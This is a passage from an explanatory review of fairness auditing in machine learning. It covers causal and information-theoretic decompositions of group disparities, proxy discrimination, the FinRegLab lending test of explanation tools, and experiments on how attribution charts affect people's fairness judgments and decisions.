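\text{spurious} &= \sum_{z,w} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A,w,z]\;P(w \mid A,z)\;\bigl[P(z \mid B) - P(z \mid A)\bigr] \\
\text{indirect} &= \sum_{z,w} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A,w,z]\;\bigl[P(w \mid B,z) - P(w \mid A,z)\bigr]\;P(z \mid B) \\
\text{direct} &= \sum_{z,w} \bigl[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid B,w,z] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A,w,z]\bigr]\;P(w \mid B,z)\;P(z \mid B)
\end{aligned}$$

where *Y* is the score or decision. The formulas start with group A and switch the common causes, the mediators and finally the treatment of the group itself to group B's. The three changes therefore add up to the gap. Zhang and Bareinboim also give a version with the order reversed, and the two versions can divide the gap differently when the features interact. A Shapley value would average over the orders.

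In one example, a company hires only people with higher education, and education makes people less religious. Believers are then less likely to be hired, although religion has no effect on the decision. Standard measures of causal effects are zero, and the whole gap is spurious. A spurious gap can still be harmful, since the term also covers *redlining*, in which lenders refuse service to neighbourhoods whose residents are mostly from one racial group.

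In one simulation, a gap of 0.352 consisted of a spurious effect of 0.231, an indirect effect of 0.046 and a direct effect of 0.075, so removing the spurious effect would narrow the gap the most. In another, direct and indirect effects of about 0.8 almost cancelled, and the total gap was 0.009.

The formulas require the records to include every common cause. If one is missing, its effect can appear as direct discrimination. An auditor who can query the model can check for a direct effect by changing the protected attribute and rerunning the model, but the division between indirect and spurious effects depends on the diagram. If an analyst assumed that religion affects education, instead of the reverse, the company's whole gap would count as indirect.

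### When nobody can query the model

An outside auditor may have only a file of applicants' features and decisions, and loan officers may have changed some of the model's recommendations. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022) proposes a measure for such cases. It defines the disparity as the *mutual information* between the protected attribute and the decision, which is how many bits of information each gives about the other. The value function assigns each set of features its *redundant information*, the part of that mutual information that the set also contains. The Shapley formula then divides the redundant information of the full set among the individual features.

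In the lending example, sex and the score share about 0.12 bits of information. Low-paid occupations and low incomes are equally informative about sex, since each applies to 60% of women and 20% of men. Occupation and income therefore get 0.06 bits each, although the model uses only income. Dutta and colleagues call these *potential* contributions, because an auditor who cannot change the inputs cannot tell which feature produced the decision.

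If the shares add up to less than the disparity, the decisions contain information about the group that the recorded features do not. A loan officer who met the applicants and treated women differently could produce this shortfall.

The measure can miss discrimination. Suppose a college admits high-scoring applicants from one group and low-scoring applicants from the other, and half of each group has high scores. Both groups have the same admission rate, so the disparity is zero and the measure assigns zero to each feature. The corresponding Shapley calculation, which requires access to the model, reveals the offsetting effects by assigning +½ bit to group membership and −½ bit to the score. The potential contributions are never negative, and a value in bits does not show which group is worse off.

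### Evidence on proxies

*FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) describes a tool that checks datasets for unfairness inside a code editor. On the Adult census data, race had a SHAP importance of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education. But the ratio between racial groups' rates of predicted high income was 0.564, below the 0.8 that the 80% rule requires.

The SHAP importance and the ratio are consistent, because the importance describes the model's use of race and the ratio compares the groups' results. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that other features act as proxies for race. That is plausible, but they did not divide the gap among the features, so their results do not identify the proxies. The figures describe a neural network that the tool trained for itself, tested on 500 people.

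Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, show how removing a protected attribute can create a proxy. In their example, loan officers set interest rates by salary $x_1$ and race $z$, and ignore postcode $x_2$. With the features on comparable scales and a base rate of $\beta_0$, the rate is

$$y = \beta_0 - x_1 - z$$

Salary is unrelated to race and postcode, but postcode and race have a correlation of *r*. A linear model trained without race learns

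$$\hat y = \beta_0 - x_1 - r x_2$$

Postcode had no influence on the original decisions, but the new model uses it to reproduce part of the effect of race. Grabowicz and colleagues call this *induced discrimination*. They propose training the model with race as an input and then averaging its output over the population's distribution of race. This removes the influence of race without giving postcode any influence.

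They also tested several methods designed to make models fairer. In one simulation, two features were correlated with the protected attribute, but only the first affected the outcome. Methods that enforced equal approval rates or equalised odds gave the second feature more influence as its correlation with the attribute grew. Its influence offset that of the first feature, so the models met the fairness requirement with less loss of accuracy.

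On COMPAS, German credit and census data, most of these methods produced smaller gaps in approval rates than the averaging method. However, they were less accurate, and they either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of at least one of the two features most correlated with it. Grabowicz and colleagues count such changes in influence as induced discrimination. A lender that wants equal approval rates might accept them, since closing a gap is hard without changing any feature's influence.

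These experiments suggest that an auditor can train models with and without the protected attribute and use attributions to see which features gain influence when it is removed, as marital status and relationship did in the census experiment by Begley and colleagues.

### Proxies in a single decision

In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) look for proxies in individual decisions. They explain a decision with a minimal set of the applicant's features that guarantees the model's output, then check whether everyone who could really have those features belongs to the same protected group.

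Sonna and Grastien give the example of a man whom a simple model of German credit data rates as a good risk. His age, savings, length of last credit, single status and wish to buy a car guarantee that rating. This explanation does not mention gender, but it fits only men because the data include no single women borrowing for a car. They count it as proxy discrimination.

They still judge the decision fair, because a woman who is not single but has the same age, savings and credit length gets the same result. That conclusion depends on their choice of her as his counterpart. The finding of proxy discrimination is also fragile, because it depends on a pattern in one dataset. A detailed explanation may fit so few people that they all happen to be men, even if gender had nothing to do with the decision.

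Sonna and Grastien also prove that, when such a pattern exists, two models can agree about every real applicant, as models P and Q do in the overdue-debt example, even though only one of them responds to the protected attribute. So even whether a model uses a feature can depend on its output for applicants who could not exist.

### Which paths are legitimate?

Some effects of a protected attribute may be acceptable. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023) describes two ways to allow for this, both of which start from a judgment about which effects are acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues let the analyst name "resolving" features and count an effect as discrimination only if it bypasses them. Nabi and Shpitser have the analyst name the problematic paths and limit the effect along them.

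Frye and colleagues applied the idea of resolving features to simulated college admissions. In one dataset, 62% of men and 38% of women got in, and the gap arose only because more women applied to the more competitive department. When department came before gender in the calculation, gender's share was zero. In a second dataset, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals, and gender's share was not zero. The method correctly distinguished the two datasets, but only after they had decided that department was a fair reason for a difference. Someone who thought the college had put too few places in the departments women preferred could reject that decision without disputing the calculations.

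Occupation raises the same question in lending. The invented example attributes 2 points of the gap to the difference in occupations and 2 to unequal pay, but people can still disagree about how much of the gap is unjustified.

| View | Unjustified part of the 4-point gap |
|---|---|
| Income affects repayment, so the lender may use it however the difference arose | 0 |
| Differences in occupation are acceptable, but unequal pay is not | 2 |
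| Neither difference should count against women | 4 |

The argument for accepting occupation is that people choose their work and that it affects their ability to repay. Grabowicz and colleagues cite research finding that people tend to consider a feature fairer when it reflects a choice. The argument against is that discrimination can limit which jobs women get. People who agree that unequal pay is wrong can still disagree about whether the lender should correct for it. Grabowicz and colleagues would have the lender use a salary with the effect of discrimination removed, which they think the employer is better placed to calculate, but a borrower has to repay from the actual salary.

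Some criteria are easier to defend as a business necessity, such as Dutta and colleagues' example of a coding test for software engineers. Postcode is harder to defend because of redlining, though a mortgage lender could argue that local house prices affect its losses. According to Grabowicz and colleagues, legal texts usually define forbidden influences clearly, but which relationships are fair is decided case by case. They also warn that a company could claim business necessity for almost any feature that improves its predictions.

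An approved causal path can still have too much influence on a score. Suppose house prices justify adding 2 points for living in a certain postcode, but the model adds 5 because postcode stands in for race, which was removed from its inputs. An attribution can show that postcode adds 5 points, but an auditor needs data on losses from comparable loans to find out that only 2 are justified. Those losses may themselves reflect past discrimination.

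## Whether attributions help people and auditors find unfair decisions

Attributions can be calculated correctly and still be of little use to a lender for explaining refusals or reducing a disparity. FinRegLab, an American nonprofit research organisation, ran the most thorough test in lending. It asked seven companies that sell explanation tools to analyse the same credit models, and the researchers added open-source versions of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. Blattner and Spiess (2023) report the results in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. The models used American credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. Two were simple and had few features, while the other two, a boosted-tree model and a neural network, were complex and had hundreds.

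### Finding the features behind refusals

The companies and researchers used their tools to pick four features that explained the refusal of each of 3,000 applicants with a predicted probability of default above 10%. Nobody knows the true reasons in real data, so Blattner and Spiess tested the choices indirectly. They looked for another applicant with nearly the same values for the four features and checked whether the model would approve that person. An approval would suggest that something else had caused the refusal. They also changed the four features in the applicant's favour and ran the model again. The table shows averages for the two complex models.

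| How the tool chose the four features | Similar applicants approved | Refused applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Largest positive Shapley values (4 tools) | 4% | 13% |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

Two other tools ranked Shapley values by size and ignored the sign. With their choices, the model would have approved 15% and 24% of the similar applicants. A large negative value counts in the applicant's favour, so it cannot be a reason for refusal. A lender could avoid this mistake without a new method.

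LIME did much better on the logistic regression, probably because its linear approximation suits that kind of model. Changing the features it picked got 16% of refused applicants approved, compared with 9% for the features with the largest positive Shapley values.

Changing the four features that even the best tool picked out rarely reversed a refusal by a complex model, because each of the hundreds of features had only a small effect and some applicants were far from the cutoff. The companies also looked for changes that an applicant could make within a year. With the complex models, these often didn't lead to approval unless the applicant changed many features or changed a few by unrealistic amounts. A list of four features can therefore explain a refusal fairly but give the applicant poor advice on how to get approved.

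The tools also disagreed with one another. For the complex models, two tools that used the largest positive Shapley values shared an average of 1.8 of their four features, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. The figures only partly support Blattner and Spiess's conclusion that grouping similar features removes much of the disagreement among the better tools. Grouping the features into 14 categories, such as loan balance and mild delinquency, raised the agreement from 1.8 to 2.3. Grouping them by type of loan raised it to 3.1, but this grouping had only four categories, and even an average pair of tools agreed on 3.5. The reasons in a refusal notice could therefore depend on which company's software the lender had bought.

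### Acting on the features behind a disparity

The companies and researchers also picked ten features to explain the disparity between minority applicants and others. The credit records did not include race or ethnicity, so the researchers inferred minority status.

To test the choices, Blattner and Spiess resampled the applicants until a chosen feature had about the same distribution in both groups. They then recalculated the *adverse impact ratio*, the ratio of approval rates used in the 80% rule. For the boosted-tree model, equalising one chosen feature raised the ratio by an average of 0.12, compared with 0.04 for a random feature. Equalising three chosen features raised it by 0.24, compared with 0.10 for three random ones.

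The best tools measured both how much the model relied on a feature and how closely the feature was related to minority status. It made little difference whether they measured reliance with SHAP, LIME or permutation importance. Tools that did not measure reliance did much worse.

Resampling also changes features correlated with the chosen one. When Blattner and Spiess changed only the ten chosen features, in the direction expected to help minority applicants, the boosted-tree model's average ratio fell from 0.63 to 0.51. The features described how the groups differed, but changing them without the correlated features did not reliably reduce the disparity.

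Two companies recommended dropping the features they had identified and retraining the model. For the boosted-tree model, following one company's recommendation reduced the disparity but also made the model much less accurate, while following the other's reduced accuracy without reducing the disparity. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in a short paper from the same project, suggest that finding the features behind a disparity may be less useful for reducing it in machine-learning models than in traditional ones. This is probably because a model with hundreds of features can recover most of the information in the dropped features from the remaining ones. Dropping marital status worked better in an earlier census experiment, where the model had only seven features, but accuracy fell there too.

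Three automated methods did better. The first trained the model to minimise its prediction errors plus a penalty for the gap between the groups, and varying the penalty produced a range of models to choose from. The second combined this approach with another technique for reducing bias during training. The third tried many combinations of features and settings without using minority status, so that a separate team could compare the resulting models. The table shows the fairest boosted-tree model from each method at a 20% cutoff.

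| | Minority applicants approved | Other applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, approximately | 56% | 78% | 0.72 |
| Smallest improvement | 66% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Middle | 67% | 78% | 0.86 |
| Largest | 76% | 86% | 0.88 |

These models were less accurate, and the false approval rate for minority applicants rose by 7, 8 and 16 percentage points respectively. The improvements largely carried over to a new set of applicants with a larger share of minorities. All three methods require only a way to measure the disparity in each candidate model, not a list of the features behind it. However, some lenders worry that using minority status in training could itself count as discrimination.

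The comparison is somewhat unfair to the companies that dropped features. The data provider hid many feature names, so the companies could use little of their knowledge of credit, and nobody refined the models as thoroughly as a lender would. Someone who understood the features might have found better replacements for the dropped ones.

### What people notice and what they decide

Attributions might still help by alerting people to unfairness. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 160 online workers and a logistic regression trained on COMPAS data to predict reoffending. Each worker saw predictions for six defendants and rated the fairness of each prediction from 1 to 7. Half of the workers saw predictions from a model that counted being black against a defendant, and the rest saw predictions from one trained on corrected data. Some cases were so close to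 the cutoff that changing the defendant's race would reverse the prediction.

Each worker saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- The weight of each feature in the model, shown as plus and minus signs.
- The percentage of people with each characteristic who had the predicted outcome.
- The changes to single features that would reverse the prediction.
- The outcomes of identical or similar people.

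The list of weights is the closest to an attribution, although it was the same for every defendant. It was less effective at exposing the cases that depended on race than the third kind of explanation (p = 0.02), which could include a direct statement that a white defendant would have received a different prediction.

The workers' existing opinions also affected their fairness ratings. About a third thought using race to predict crime was fair or were neutral about it, and this group did not rate the biased model as less fair than the corrected one. An explanation that reveals a model's use of race will therefore not persuade everyone that using it is wrong.

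Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) measured people's decisions as well as their fairness ratings in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 350 people to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The loans were real, but the researchers added an invented gender or university to each record and trained a model to be biased against women. Participants saw either the gender or the university, which could be a women's college and so a proxy for gender.

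Each participant saw the model's predictions while judging ten applicants. The model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, so the women's rate was 0.67 times the men's. A chart also showed 206 participants how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. All the participants then learned that the model had failed the 80% rule, and some of those who saw universities also learned which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

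| | Gender shown: recognised unfairness | Gender shown: women's acceptance relative to men's | University shown: recognised unfairness | University shown: women's acceptance relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of explanations alone | More often | Lower | No clear change | Lower |
| Effect of disclosure without explanations | No clear change | No clear change | More often, if told about the colleges | No clear change |
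| Effect of disclosure with explanations | No clear change | No clear change | More often | Higher |

The first row is the most troubling because the charts helped people see that a model using gender was unfair, yet those people accepted fewer women than participants without charts did. When the bias came through the university, the charts again led people to accept fewer women and did not help them notice the problem. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise the model's predictions instead of questioning them.

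The charts also made participants' predictions more accurate, but this is weak evidence in the charts' favour. The researchers had linked gender to repayment in the data, so participants could become more accurate by copying the model's bias.

The improvement in the last row is encouraging, but all participants received some form of disclosure between the two rounds. Part of the improvement could therefore have come from practice, or from a fairness question they all answered after the first round.

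Other experiments found that explanations changed how far people relied on a model without reliably making their decisions fairer. According to Goyal and colleagues, Schoeffer and colleagues found that explanations highlighting protected features made a model seem less fair. People who thought it less fair overrode it more often, even when this made the decisions less fair. Wang and colleagues found that explanations led people to make less fair decisions, and that the effect lasted after the researchers took the model away.

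*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a more recent experiment on parole decisions, compared a model's ordinary advice with advice that included explanations about fairness, and the result was more hopeful. This does not contradict the loan experiment, because explanations about fairness have a different purpose from a list of features that raised or lowered a score.

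In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024), Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles and identified seven typical claims about how explanations improve fairness. They found that the claims were often vague, did not specify the kind of fairness, or overstated what the methods could do. The loan experiment shows why it matters which benefit is claimed, since the same charts helped people recognize bias but made their decisions worse.

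### Whether explanations are equally good for everyone

Explanations may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe comparing groups by average *fidelity* (how well the explanation matches the model), *stability* (whether similar people get similar explanations) and *sparsity* (whether the explanation is short enough to understand).

A shortage of minority records can reduce fidelity, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model adds 10 points for a late payment in group A but only 2 in group B, because members of B usually have other features that soften its effect. Group A makes up 90% of applicants, and late payments are equally common in both groups. An analyst who fits one linear explanation to everyone gets a coefficient of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. That coefficient is off by 0.8 points for group A and 7.2 points for group B, though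 the average error across all applicants is only 1.4 points.

Exact Shapley values avoid this error because they are computed from the model itself. But estimates of conditional Shapley values are least reliable for combinations of features that few people in the data have.

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), Balagopalan and colleagues found significant differences between groups in the fidelity of explanations, across two types of model and four explanation methods. They used data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice. Dai and colleagues (2022) found that explanation quality was more likely to differ between groups when the model was complex and strongly non-linear.

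*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews more than 300 publications and names three causes of unequal explanations: unrepresentative data, a poor match between the explanation method and the model, and advice that is harder for one group to act on. A lender that tests its explanations should therefore report fidelity for each group, since a good average can hide poor results for a small group.

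### Finding the decisions that a protected attribute changed

An auditor with time to review only some decisions might start with those in which protected features have the largest attributions. Barach (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*. The main test used census records instead of hiring records, and a predicted income above $50,000 stood in for advancing to the next stage. The model used sex, race and whether the person was over 40, along with education, working hours and type of employer.

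Barach replaced the protected features of 14,653 people with fixed values meant to represent the advantaged groups and ran the model again. This changed 8.0% of the decisions. Only 0.9% of all decisions went from reject to advance, so the other 7.1% went from advance to reject.

Barach then tested how well several measures could identify the changed decisions, using the AUC, for which 0.5 is chance.

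| Measure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Size of the change in score after replacing the protected features | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the cutoff | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Protected features' share of the total attribution size | 0.265 |

The last measure fails because it ignores the cutoff. Suppose the average score is 40, higher scores are better, and applicants advance at 50. One applicant has attributions of −10 for protected features and −10 for qualifications, which give a score of 20. Protected features make up half of the total attribution size, but without them the applicant would still score only 30. Another applicant has −4 for protected features and +12 for qualifications, which give a score of 48. Protected features make up only a quarter of the total, but without them the applicant would score 52 and advance.

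An AUC of 0.265 is well below chance, so reversing the ranking would have given 0.735. The AUC was probably this low because only 13% of people advanced, and those near the cutoff tended to have strong qualifications, which made the protected share small. Barach concludes that attribution size in general is a poor guide, but the experiment tested only this ratio.

In the best result in the table, Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes in score would find 55% of the wrongly rejected people, compared with 6% when reviewing by group. This result is partly circular, because the same change in score determines which decisions count as changed. It also matters less than it seems, because an auditor who has both scores for everyone can list all the people whose decision changed without ranking them.

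Barach's explanations for individual decisions are less reliable than rerunning the model with the protected features replaced. In one such rerun, a rejected woman's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3. The explanation attributed 9.8 points of her disadvantage to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race, which adds up to 21.5 of the 38-point rise. It doesn't account for the rest because it came from a separate linear approximation of the model.

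Correcting every changed decision raised the ratio of women's to men's advancement rates from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. Barach attributes the remaining gap to qualifications, such as education and working hours, that are correlated with the protected features. An auditor who examined only the changed decisions would have missed this part of the disparity.

### When the company under audit supplies the attributions

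Auditors often depend on the company they are auditing for information about its model, and a company can make attributions look innocuous even when its decisions discriminate. Auditors must therefore measure the disparity itself, using the company's actual decisions and, where possible, their outcomes. They also need to confirm that the attributions describe the model that made those decisions, not a retrained version. If the attributions do not add up to the measured gap, they are wrong or describe something other than that gap. Even if they do add up, the individual shares may be wrong.

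Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that explanations calculated after training can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. They also warn that equal outcomes are not enough. A model could approve two applicants who differ only in their protected group, but penalise one more heavily for debt and reward the other more generously for income. They propose that explanations should have the same distribution in both groups for people with the same relevant features:

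$$P\bigl(E(X) \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = a\bigr) = P\bigl(E(X) \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = b\bigr)$$

Here *E*(*X*) is a person's explanation, $X_{\text{rel}}$ is the set of relevant features, and *a* and *b* are the two groups. If late payments counted as relevant, a lender would not fail this condition merely because they were more common in one group, as it would under the "equal treatment" test of Mougan and colleagues. But someone has to decide which features are relevant, and a lender that made that choice itself could include a proxy such as postcode.
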